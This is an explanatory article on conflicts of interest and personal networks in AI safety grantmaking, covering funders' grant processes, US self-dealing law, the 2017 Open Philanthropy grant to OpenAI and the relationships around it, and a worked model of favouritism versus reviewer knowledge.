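# Conflicts of interest and personal networks in AI safety grantmaking

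## How AI safety grants are decided and what counts as a conflict of interest

AI safety grantmaking funds research, policy work and training meant to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the money comes from a few very rich donors, and small organisations choose the recipients on their behalf. The people who make those choices often know the applicants as former colleagues, friends, housemates or relatives. Some also have links to frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. Here, a tie means any family, romantic, social, professional or financial link between someone who influences a grant and a person or organisation it affects. People in the field disagree about whether ties make grant decisions better informed or lead grantmakers to favour their friends.

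### From first contact to payment

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work, and its *Grantmaking Process* describes how it makes a typical grant. The organisation runs open calls for proposals only occasionally, and its staff find most grantees themselves. Helen Toner wrote in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, an account from the organisation's early years, that staff often heard about projects from other people in the field. Personal ties can therefore matter before anyone has made a decision. For example, a researcher who wants to leave her university and start a small group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour will probably not begin by filling in a form. If a former colleague mentions her to the right person, she gets a conversation. An equally able researcher whom nobody mentions is never considered, and no rejection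 is recorded.

The applicant talks with a grant investigator, the staff member who examines a proposal and recommends whether to fund it. An investigator who likes the idea usually writes a short note to senior colleagues and, if they agree, starts a fuller investigation, which takes one to three months and about twenty hours of the applicant's time. The investigator decides which doubts to press and which outside experts to ask, and a personal tie could influence either choice. The experts can have ties too, since in a small field the person best placed to judge a project may have trained its founder or may compete with her for money.

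Next the investigator sends a longer write-up to a manager and to senior leadership, who usually decide within two weeks without hearing from the applicant again. These approvers may know the applicant too, but more often they know her mainly through the investigator's account. In 2017, Toner described a "50/40/10 rule" for how far approvers had to be persuaded. For at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking, senior staff had to understand and support the case. For up to another 40%, they had to be able to easily imagine supporting the grant if they knew more. The last 10% only had to pass basic checks. Coefficient Giving still lets certain senior staff recommend some "discretionary" grants outside the standard procedure. When approvers defer this much, they have little independent knowledge to help them correct an investigator who judges a friend too generously.

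Payment is the last step. Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs most of the staff, generally does not pay grants itself but recommends them to a sister organisation or an outside partner. One such partner is the Good Ventures Foundation, which belongs to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna and is the main source of the money. Others are charities that host donor-advised funds, which are accounts that a donor pays into and later suggests grants from. The partner carries out its own legal checks and has the final say, but more than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving's approvers had conditionally accepted were funded. So in practice the approvers decide. A donor's ties matter before that decision, because staff know what the donor will or will not support.

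The investigator usually stays in touch with the grantee after payment, commonly checking in every six months. Coefficient Giving does not require formal written reports by default. So the person who argued for the grant is often the first to hear how it went, and a renewal request starts from what they heard.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers a round in which twelve "recommenders" each entered figures for how much good additional money would do at each applicant organisation, and revised them as they talked to one another. Tallinn entered figures for how far he wished to defer to each recommender, software combined the two sets, and he could make final adjustments. An application normally needs a small advance, called a speculation grant, before it enters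 this process. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers picks the people who approve these advances, whom SFF calls "trusted individuals". No single investigator controls a case, but more people's ties can affect the decision. Three of the twelve recommenders chose to stay anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their ties.

### Why funders lean on people they trust

AI safety projects mostly try to prevent disasters that have not happened, by indirect means such as training researchers or drafting a law. If the disaster never comes, it is hard to tell which grants helped. A charity that hands out mosquito nets, by contrast, can point to trials that counted deaths with and without nets. Many AI safety applicants are also starting something new and have no results to show. Funders can read an applicant's papers or find out where the graduates of a training course now work, but that is better evidence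 of competence than of reduced risk.

AI safety funders usually rely on judgment-based grantmaking, which means deciding mainly on the considered opinion of informed people. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* recommends that ordinary donors generally give through pooled funds with specialist grantmakers, because the field moves quickly and impact is hard to measure. Donors' trust in these grantmakers can be quite personal. In 2026, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund for small and early projects, decided to step back and close the fund rather than hand it to successors. They explained in *Closing the LTFF* that this was the right course because donors had trusted them to spend the money as intended.

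Many of these funders also practise hits-based giving, which accepts many failed grants in the hope that a few very large successes make up for them. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths with another of the same size that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, and Coefficient Giving would regard them as equally promising. A funder that thinks this way cannot insist on strong evidence, because that would exclude most novel work. It looks instead for people with good records and builds close relationships with the best-informed people in each field. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation, therefore argued in 2016 against putting extreme weight on avoiding conflicts of interest.

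This approach makes it very hard to tell from results whether a funder showed favouritism, which means rating an applicant higher because of a tie rather than quality. An impartial funder that makes twenty grants, each with a 10% chance of success, should expect two successes. If favouritism halved those chances, the funder should expect one. But the impartial funder would still have one success or none about 39% of the time, so a poor record over twenty grants is only weak evidence of favouritism.

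### Kinds of conflict

A conflict of interest is a private interest or relationship that could improperly influence an official decision, or could reasonably appear to. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* similarly defines it as an actual or perceived conflict between a person's private interests and their official responsibilities.

A *financial* conflict of interest arises when the decision-maker stands to gain or lose money, for example because an investigator holds shares in a company that a grant would affect or has taken fees from the applicant. A *relational* conflict comes from personal closeness. The policy asks investigators to list family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, and professional mentors and mentees. It does not name housemates, but its catch-all for any other interest that may cause a conflict seems to cover them.

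The third source is *divided roles*, where one person owes loyalty to two organisations whose interests may differ, whether or not money or friendship is involved. In 2023 the chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund for effective altruism infrastructure also worked for Open Philanthropy, which had supported EA Funds, the body that ran both. The *EA Funds organisational update* of that year announced that both chairs planned to step down, as part of an effort to separate the organisations. The arrangement could be awkward even if nobody behaved badly, because a chair who thought a project too weak for one employer might still have to decide whether the other should fund it.

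Conflicts can also be actual, potential or perceived, depending on how close they are to a decision. Suppose an investigator once ran a company with a man who now works in AI safety. If he applies for a grant and she is assigned the application, the conflict is actual. If he has not applied but might well do so, it is potential. If the application comes from an organisation he left last year, she may have no stake in it, but an outsider who knew the history could reasonably wonder whether she was impartial. That conflict is perceived, and it can damage trust in the funder even when the decision was sound.

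In all these cases the conflict is a situation, not an act. An investigator whose sister applies for a grant has a conflict as soon as the application arrives, even if she then judges it fairly, or too harshly for fear of seeming partial. She commits misconduct if she hides the relationship or lets it decide the outcome. Coefficient Giving draws a similar line in its policy, promising never to hold over-disclosure against staff but warning that it may treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue. It also acknowledges that ties can give staff useful context. This benefit is the information advantage, meaning what a connected reviewer knows about an applicant's quality and an unconnected one does not. Proof of a tie is therefore not proof of favouritism, but a decision-maker who acts in good faith still has a conflict.

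### Who holds the money

A tie between a funder and an applicant matters less when the funder has many rivals, because rejected applicants can apply elsewhere, than when it dominates its field. The mid-2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates each main funder's giving to AI safety, with totals of roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Share of total | Expected 2026 | Share of total |
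|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 73% | $1B | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $350M | 20% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $30M | 2% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 6% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 14% |

The shares are approximate, and some money may be counted twice because funders also give to one another. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving covers only published grants from two of its funds, and the 2026 figure for Longview extrapolates from the first half of the year. SFF's 2025 share is probably a little too high, since *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) counts about $29 million of the round's $34.33 million in recommendations as going to AI. Correcting these figures would not change the ranking of the largest funders. Longview, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises large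 donors on where to give, so it too recommends far more money than it owns.

The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, is a small funder. It started with about $1 million and expects to make grants mostly below $150,000, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Its predecessor made more than 820 grants in nine years, totalling just under $35 million. Coefficient Giving has given more than that in a single grant, $36 million to the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). A first grant of $25,000 from a small fund may decide whether a beginner's project starts at all, but a group that wants to grow to thirty staff has very few funders to apply to.

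Coefficient Giving's share will probably fall in 2026, partly because of money from the OpenAI Foundation, which has a different kind of tie: it owns a large stake in OpenAI. Stan also reported a forecast by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that wealth from AI would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI go ahead with their planned stock market listings.

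### What the law requires

US law sets minimum rules for private foundations such as Good Ventures. Section 4941 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes "self-dealing" between a foundation and a "disqualified person". The IRS guide *Private foundations* lists the acts that count, including sales, loans, unreasonable pay and any use of the foundation's assets for a disqualified person's benefit. Under the rates in the IRS's *Taxes on self-dealing*, the recipient of an improper $100,000 payment owes $10,000 for each year or part of a year, and a further $200,000 if they do not correct it in time. Managers who knowingly take part owe 5% of the amount, and 50% if they refuse to correct it, with each tax capped at $20,000.

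The list of disqualified persons is short, however. The IRS's *IRC Section 4946* lists the foundation's substantial donors, its officers, directors and trustees, their families, businesses in which these people hold large stakes, and certain government officials. The U.S. Code (2023) limits "family" to spouses, ancestors, children, grandchildren, great-grandchildren and the spouses of those descendants. The IRS's *Member of the family* confirms that brothers and sisters do not count. So if a foundation paid a director's husband to do research of his own choosing, it would have to consider whether section 4941 prohibited the payment. If it paid her brother, unmarried partner, best friend or housemate instead, the relationship alone would not breach the section. The payment might still be a breach if she benefited from it herself, for instance as the housemate's landlord.

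Grants to charities raise even fewer difficulties. A grant is not self-dealing merely because an officer or trustee of the charity also manages the foundation or is one of the foundation's main donors. The IRS applied this principle in 1975 to a foundation that gave money to a hospital while two people served as trustees of both. Many AI safety groups are charities or receive their money through one, and SFF will not fund an individual who has no such sponsor, so the self-dealing rule seldom restricts grants in this field. Public charities, which include the hosts of donor-advised funds, face a separate rule on excessive benefits to insiders. In the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, that rule's definition of family does include siblings and their spouses, but it also leaves out friends and housemates.

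What the public can learn about a grant depends on how the money is routed. A private foundation files a public annual return, Form 990-PF. ASPA's *IRS 990-PF Forms* notes that the return lists every grant recipient and the amount. The foundation must also name its contributors, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. The form's questions about self-dealing cover only the kinds listed in the statute. A host of donor-advised funds also files a public return, but the IRS generally does not require it to name its donors, and the return does not show which donor suggested which grant. An ordinary limited liability company files no comparable public return. Coefficient Giving voluntarily publishes a database of grants but leaves some out.

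None of these returns has a line for reporting a friendship between a grant investigator and a charity's founder, so the funder's own policy determines whether outsiders learn of it.

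## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and the relationships around it

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. He shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them. Critics of ties in AI safety grantmaking cite this case more than any other, and defenders point out that the funder itself disclosed the relationships.

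### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a partnership

Open Philanthropy (2017) said it would pay the grant in three yearly installments of $10 million. It was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, including salaries. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), serious analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

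Open Philanthropy thought that general support would probably do some good on its own, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned that AI might transform the world within twenty years, and that if this happened, the leading laboratories would have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. A funder close to one of these laboratories would understand the technology better and get to know leading researchers, and might also make safety research a more respectable career.

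Open Philanthropy therefore looked for organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build such AI, were advancing the field and employed top researchers. It judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. A third company, Vicarious, might have qualified but published too little for Open Philanthropy to tell. DeepMind already belonged to Google, so OpenAI was the only independent nonprofit of the two, which was a reason to choose it that was unrelated to anyone's living arrangements.

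Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers. It justified the amount by appealing to hits-based giving, and noted that OpenAI had enough other income not to depend on the grant. It added that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult". The two organisations had also disagreed in the past. OpenAI had at first emphasised spreading AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought it might be safer to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement, though it expected that new ones might appear.

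### What the disclosure covered

Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationships in two sentences near the end of the account. It first stated that "OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano" were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and "live in the same house as Holden". It then added that "Holden is engaged to Dario's sister Daniela." It did not say whether Daniela Amodei worked at OpenAI.

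These sentences describe both relational conflicts and divided roles. Amodei and Christiano advised the funder while working for the grantee, and Karnofsky was about to help govern the grantee while leading the funder. The family ties fell outside the tax rules on self-dealing. Outsiders know about them because Open Philanthropy chose to publish them. Five months later, it generally stopped publishing such disclosures.

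Its description of the process is much less detailed. OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support and a partnership. Staff then visited OpenAI's office and talked to its leaders. They also consulted other organisations, including safety groups and AI laboratories, and Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers. The judgment that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best candidates rested "in large part" on the advisers' views. Open Philanthropy did not say whether Amodei and Christiano gave any of those views, or how many other technical advisers it asked.

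The published account also did not name the grant investigator or the people who approved the grant, and it did not mention recusal. The investigator reviewed the account but did not write it, and OpenAI staff read it before publication. Karnofsky may have withdrawn from some part of the decision without a public record. Open Philanthropy seems to have regarded the ties partly as an advantage, since it expected "informal relationships" between the two staffs, and their shared location in San Francisco, to help them communicate.

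### Hoffman's objection

Ben Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (April 2017) that Open Philanthropy had paid much more than $30 million for its board seat. Some people had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only about 3% of the billion dollars associated with OpenAI. Hoffman reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else from the deal. He thought this was an endorsement, because by donating, Open Philanthropy was vouching for OpenAI as a safety project. By his count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

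Hoffman did not mention the shared house or the engagement, and his argument would be just as strong if Karnofsky had known nobody at OpenAI. He worried about the tie the grant created between a safety funder and an AI developer. His post is therefore weak evidence of favouritism.

A commenter writing as Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with "the strongest link" between the two organisations, accused Hoffman of treating the matter as social manoeuvring. The commenter offered three innocent explanations, and later made clear that they were invented. The first was that OpenAI would have given Karnofsky the seat for free, and asked for money only so that it could turn other organisations away. The second was that both sides had a good project that they needed to keep secret, and the third was that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $30 million on AI and nobody else could absorb it.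 Hoffman thought the first explanation was mostly right and compatible with his own. He declined to speculate about secret plans. He noted that the third contradicted the published account, which said the main benefit came from the partnership and not from what the money would buy.

He also objected more generally to defending a grant this way. If people respond to every puzzling decision by inventing a story in which it makes sense, he wrote, it becomes hard to uphold common standards of behaviour. The same objection applies to personal ties, because outsiders can test only the reasons a funder publishes. If a defence depends on unpublished reasons, outsiders have to trust the people whose impartiality is in doubt.

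Another commenter disputed Hoffman's premise, noting that OpenAI's backers had pledged a billion dollars but that OpenAI might have received little of it. Later figures support the commenter. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of roughly $32 million. One payment of $10 million would have covered nearly a third of that. Hoffman had also argued that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was helping to enlarge an organisation that he believed was increasing the danger from AI. But an impartial grantmaker could have taken either side of that disagreement about OpenAI.

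Commenters also doubted that anyone would treat the grant as proof of OpenAI's commitment to safety. Hoffman replied that he was thinking of people who would arrive a year later, see Open Philanthropy funding both OpenAI and the groups best placed to criticise it, and assume that everyone agreed if those groups kept quiet. One participant accepted most of his analysis of the social effect but remained undecided about whether the effect was bad.

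### The same people after 2017

Much of what now makes the relationships look consequential happened after the grant. In March 2017, OpenAI had no for-profit arm, nobody could hold shares in it, and Anthropic did not exist. But people could already know that Karnofsky would help oversee the employer of his housemates and future brother-in-law.

That conflict soon grew. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, so Karnofsky's board duties included safety work led by a man he had been living with. Daniela Amodei also went to work at OpenAI. A member of the public who questioned Karnofsky in 2023 wrote that Amodei and her brother had both become vice-presidents there after Karnofsky joined the board. In reply, Karnofsky confirmed that she had worked at OpenAI and did not dispute the sequence. A disclosure written in March 2017 could not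 have included any of this, so readers could have followed the conflict as it developed only if Open Philanthropy had updated the disclosure.

*Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that the Amodeis left with other colleagues in late 2020 to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, reportedly citing the potential conflict created by his wife's part in the new company. But he remained a leader of Open Philanthropy, so one of the people running the largest funder of AI safety work was now married to the president of a frontier lab.

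In 2023 Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy to work directly on AI safety, beginning with safety standards for AI companies. He had disclosed that his wife owned equity in OpenAI and Anthropic, and a reader asked how he would handle the conflict. He answered that she had made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity but had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. He said that he often opened meetings by mentioning the conflict, and that he might limit himself to giving advice without formal powers or decide that he could not work on standards at all. He added that employees of AI companies had a more direct conflict than his and that nobody could exclude them from the discussion.

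He left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, in 2024, partly, he said, because Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. His new post carried no authority over grants. When someone asked whether he would lose a lot of money if governments paused AI development, he said that his wife had no immediate plan to sell or give away all her Anthropic shares. He wrote that the decision was hers and that the shares carried voting rights that could affect how the company was governed. In any case, he "could still not claim impartiality when married to the President of a company". He added that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that the policies he favoured would, if anything, probably make the shares less valuable, though he did not expect this to reassure everyone.

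At Carnegie, Karnofsky wrote about the principles behind voluntary safety commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company intends to take as its models become more dangerous. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on the policy. Mathews and Goldman wrote about the move a month later, before the company had announced it, and Anthropic confirmed that he reported to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is an affiliate, gives the same sequence of jobs.

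The sums involved have since grown much larger. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) describes them as leading one of the world's most valuable companies. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in October that each held about 240 million shares, worth some $14 billion. The founders have promised to give most of their wealth away. If Daniela Amodei donated 80% of a $14 billion stake, she would keep about $2.8 billion.

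She is now also chair of Anthropic's board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing. Under the structure in the filing, the founders together control 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters through a special share with no economic value, while a separate trust elects most of the directors. This seems to weaken one reason Karnofsky gave in 2024 for her keeping her ordinary shares, unless the founders need their ordinary shares to keep their part of the special vote.

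Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later became a senior adviser at the US government centre that tests frontier AI models. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). When it announced the appointment, the foundation said that he would recuse himself in his government role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Open Philanthropy could have answered the main procedural question about the 2017 grant with a similar statement.

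### What recusal or an outside reviewer could have changed

A strict recusal rule would have applied from the time OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy. It would have barred Karnofsky from helping to turn a request for safety research money into a proposal for general support and a board seat. Amodei and Christiano could have answered factual questions, as any applicant's staff do, but could not have advised Open Philanthropy on how their employer compared with other laboratories. Open Philanthropy would probably have lost little, because an independent researcher could have judged OpenAI's technical standing from its published work.

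Its judgment that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned" would have been harder to replace. Someone who lives with two of a laboratory's researchers may hear how its leaders talk about safety when no funder is present, but he may also find it painful to conclude that his friends work for the wrong people. An outside reviewer would have had less information, but could have interviewed researchers who had turned down jobs at OpenAI or asked Karnofsky what would have changed his mind.

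Recusal alone would have helped least at the approval stage. Karnofsky ran the organisation, so if he had stepped aside, the decision might well have passed to people who reported to him and knew he was due to take the board seat. An outside reviewer or the donors themselves could have refused more freely.

Open Philanthropy could also have kept the partnership but nominated someone with no personal link to OpenAI's staff for the board seat instead of Karnofsky. That person might have started with less influence, since researchers tend to listen to people they know, but would have found it easier to tell the board that the alignment team's work was poor.

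A funder with no ties to anyone involved could still have accepted the published argument and made the grant, particularly if it believed in hits-based giving. But it might have offered only $10 million, or made the second and third payments depend on what OpenAI did with the first. Open Philanthropy did not publish the alternatives it considered or what the other organisations told it, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ties affected the size or terms of the grant.

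The later reviews raise a similar difficulty. Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a fuller one after three years. One of its main questions was whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities. Karnofsky was the obvious person to ask, but he would have been assessing his own work on the board. An independent reviewer could have asked other directors and staff. Defenders of the grant have since said that the board seat led to improvements at OpenAI that confidentiality agreements prevent them from describing.

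## The case for funding people the funder knows

A year before the OpenAI grant, Karnofsky had explained in public why he would not keep his friends out of grant decisions. Open Philanthropy published the explanation in 2016 as "Hits-based Giving", an essay that is probably the fullest defence of funding people one knows. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A few grants produce most of a funder's impact.
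2. The people who can best judge neglected ideas tend to know one another, and the funder's staff move in the same circles.
3. A funder that shut out its friends' advice and applications could therefore lose some of its best grants.
4. So a funder should not put extreme weight on avoiding conflicts of interest.

### How Karnofsky supported each step

Karnofsky was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and he defended this mainly with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, advised by the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger, paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky admitted in a footnote that successes are easier to remember than failures, but he thought these donors would have been on a fairly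 short list of prominent philanthropists even before their gifts. He did not examine how they found their projects, so his examples are better evidence for the importance of rare, large successes than for relying on friends to find them.

Karnofsky drew his evidence that good judges know one another from his own organisation, Open Philanthropy. It looked for specialists with strong connections in their fields, so its programme officers were sometimes friends with many of the people best suited to advise them or receive grants. Karnofsky belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He had made friends with similar interests through the movement, shared a house with some of them, and come to value their opinions more than almost anyone's.

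In June 2016 Karnofsky welcomed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, in a post that Coefficient Giving still hosts. He disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. His circle clearly included serious researchers. But the paper was public, so a stranger could have judged it too. Knowing the researchers helps a funder more when their work is still unpublished.

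The third premise depends on how strict a rule the funder is considering. Karnofsky imagined asking his friends to recuse themselves both from advising him and from applying for money. Most conflict rules are much less strict. They stop a friend of the applicant from deciding, but the applicant can still apply and the friend can often still share what they know. Even the critic in *Request for Feedback* who called the Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy too lax wanted fund members to step back from decisions about close friends, not to ban those friends from applying. Karnofsky's argument is strong against a ban, but a funder could accept all of it and still adopt a recusal rule.

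Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* later repeated the reasoning almost word for word, warning that ruling out personal connections would mean passing over "some of our best chances at impact". But it described such connections as occasional, whereas in 2016 Karnofsky had described them as a normal result of hiring well-connected people.

### The safeguards and what became of them

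Karnofsky acknowledged that when a grant was hard to separate from the relationships around it, there was "a greatly elevated risk that we aren't being objective". He thought this would be a major problem for a funder that wanted the opportunities with the strongest evidence. For a funder looking for hits, he thought the drawbacks were less clear and that avoiding such situations would mean giving up too much.

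He listed five safeguards. Open Philanthropy would always tell the people making the decision about any relevant connections. It would look hard for other viewpoints and the best counterarguments. Key staff would try to understand the most important issues themselves, so they did not have to rely on friends and advisers. They would keep asking how their relationships might be distorting their view. They would also get input from colleagues who had no conflicts or social ties in the case.

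The last of these is probably the most useful because it involves someone else. A person who asks himself whether friendship has distorted his judgment has to use that same judgment to answer. The aim of understanding issues independently also conflicted with another part of the essay, where Karnofsky said he wanted as few people as possible to make each decision and planned to scrutinize staff less as he came to trust them. The disclosure safeguard was only internal, at least after Open Philanthropy edited the essay in August 2017 to reflect its new practice of not writing publicly about personal relationships with grantees.

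Karnofsky also accepted that the safeguards would leave some hard cases. Open Philanthropy would sometimes want to make a grant that many of its friends strongly supported and that hardly interested anyone else. He thought it should go ahead, since such grants might be among its best. Outsiders cannot tell a brilliant grant of this kind from favouritism when it is made.

Coefficient Giving published a rewritten version of the essay on November 18, 2025. The new version omits the passage about conflicts, friends and intellectual bubbles, as well as the five safeguards. Coefficient Giving still relies on close relationships and often defers to its specialists, but it now puts more weight on things a stranger could check. It looks for applicants with strong track records, tries to fund only work with clear goals and visible outputs, and has grant investigators forecast the chances of success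 and follow up on their forecasts. These changes should reduce its dependence on friends' opinions, though track records don't help newcomers who haven't had time to build one.

The passage is gone, but Coefficient Giving still treats ties as a source of useful information in its separate conflict policy. The policy also allows its legal team to require an independent reviewer or a full recusal, neither of which was among the 2016 safeguards.

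### Why delegate to people at all

Three months after the OpenAI grant, Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, described three ways for a few donors with a great deal of money to delegate grantmaking when they cannot study every grant themselves. He used research on malaria treatments as his example. Under a project-based approach, a programme officer finds a research plan and tries to convince the donors that it will succeed. Under a people-based approach, the donors choose an officer they trust and accept the recommendation without knowing the details. Under a process-based approach, several reviewers score each proposal against fixed criteria, and a preset formula combines the scores.

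Karnofsky preferred to delegate grant decisions to people. Donors usually know much less about a field than their staff do, and staff know less than the applicants. An officer who has to persuade the donors every time may recommend the grants that are easiest to explain instead of the ones she thinks best. Fixed processes have other problems. Applicants learn to write for the criteria, decisions are slow, and averaging many opinions tends to filter out the unusual projects that a hits-based funder is looking for.

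He acknowledged that heavy deference left room for staff to decide "based on e.g. relationships rather than merit". It also made everything depend on picking the right people, and he knew of no quick and reliable way to do that. In his experience, the only good way to evaluate someone was to work with them for a long time. If that is true, former colleagues have an advantage in any people-based system even when nobody wants to favour them, because the funder has already worked with them long enough to judge them, and an outsider of equal ability cannot supply the same evidence.

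Personal ties can also affect both the choice of grant officers and the officers' choice of grantees. Karnofsky and Cari Tuna looked for officers who would decide as they would with more time and knowledge, and they encouraged officers to look for grantees in the same spirit. Karnofsky's check on this was the 50/40/10 rule, under which senior staff had to be persuaded of at least half of an officer's grants. This spot check on the officer's reasoning would probably catch an officer who funded a friend's hopeless project, because the written case would be poor. It would be much less likely to catch one who funded a friend's decent project ahead of a stranger's better one, since the approvers might never read the stranger's proposal.

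### A worked example

Karnofsky's argument assumes that the knowledge a reviewer gains from a personal tie to an applicant outweighs the impartiality she loses.

Suppose a funder receives a large number of applications and funds the top tenth. The applicants' true quality follows a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance measures spread, and its square root is the standard deviation.) The reviewer cannot see quality directly. She gives each applicant a rating, which has three parts:

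rating = quality + noise + favouritism

Noise is honest error, with variance *s*. Favouritism is the amount the reviewer adds or subtracts because of how she feels about the applicant, with variance *t* across applicants. Both average zero and are independent of quality and of each other.

The first step is to find how widely the ratings spread. Variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the ratings have variance 1 + *s* + *t*. Next, the top tenth of any normal curve lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the funded applicants have an average rating of 1.755 × √(1 + *s* + *t*). But some of them got high ratings through luck or favour, and their ratings overstate how good they are. On average only the fraction 1 / (1 + *s* + *t*) of a rating reflects quality. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, make the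 same correction in a model of hiring. Multiplying the average rating by that fraction gives

expected quality of funded applicants = 1.755 / √(1 + *s* + *t*)

A reviewer with perfect information and no favourites would get 1.755, and a lottery would get 0.

Two impartial reviewers can differ in how well they know the applicants' work. One is well connected and knows it well, so her ratings contain little noise (*s* = 0.25). The applicants she funds have an average rating of 1.96, of which 80% reflects quality, so their expected quality is about 1.57. The other has only the written proposals, so her ratings are noisier (*s* = 2.25). The applicants she funds have a higher average rating, 3.16, but only 31% of it reflects quality, so their expected quality is about 0.97.

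Favouritism reduces the connected reviewer's lead:

| Variance of favouritism (*t*) | Connected reviewer | Impartial unconnected reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The two are equal when *t* = 2, because 0.25 + 2 = 2.25. At that point the connected reviewer's feelings affect her ratings more than the applicants' quality does, so she could be quite unfair and still choose better than a stranger.

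This seems to support Karnofsky, but it depends on the invented figures. In general, the connected reviewer chooses better as long as *t* is smaller than the gap between the two noise variances. If careful reading and a few phone calls cut the unconnected reviewer's noise from 2.25 to 1, the break-even point falls from 2 to 0.75. Emelianov and colleagues assume that evaluators judge some groups more accurately than others, and *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) likewise assumes that interviewers judge familiar groups more accurately. The assumption is plausible, but a funder can't use either model to find out how large the difference is in AI safety.

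### What the example leaves out

Adding a bonus to ratings changes the ranking only if some applicants get it and others don't. Suppose that half the applicants are the reviewer's friends, that friends and strangers are equally good, and that she knows everyone's work equally well (*s* = 0.25). If she adds 1 to each friend's rating, she funds about 17% of her friends and 3% of the strangers. Yet the expected quality of her grants falls only from 1.57 to 1.44, so a funder that looked only at its average results could easily miss the bias.

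The reverse mistake is to treat a list of grantees that is three-quarters friends as proof of favouritism. An impartial reviewer could produce such a list if she knows her friends' work well (*s* = 0.25) and the strangers' work badly (*s* = 2.25). Emelianov and colleagues show that if she wants the best grants and funds fewer than half the applicants, she should trust the noisy ratings less and so choose more people from the group she knows. With these figures she would fund about 15% of her friends and 5% of the strangers, with an expected quality of 1.33.

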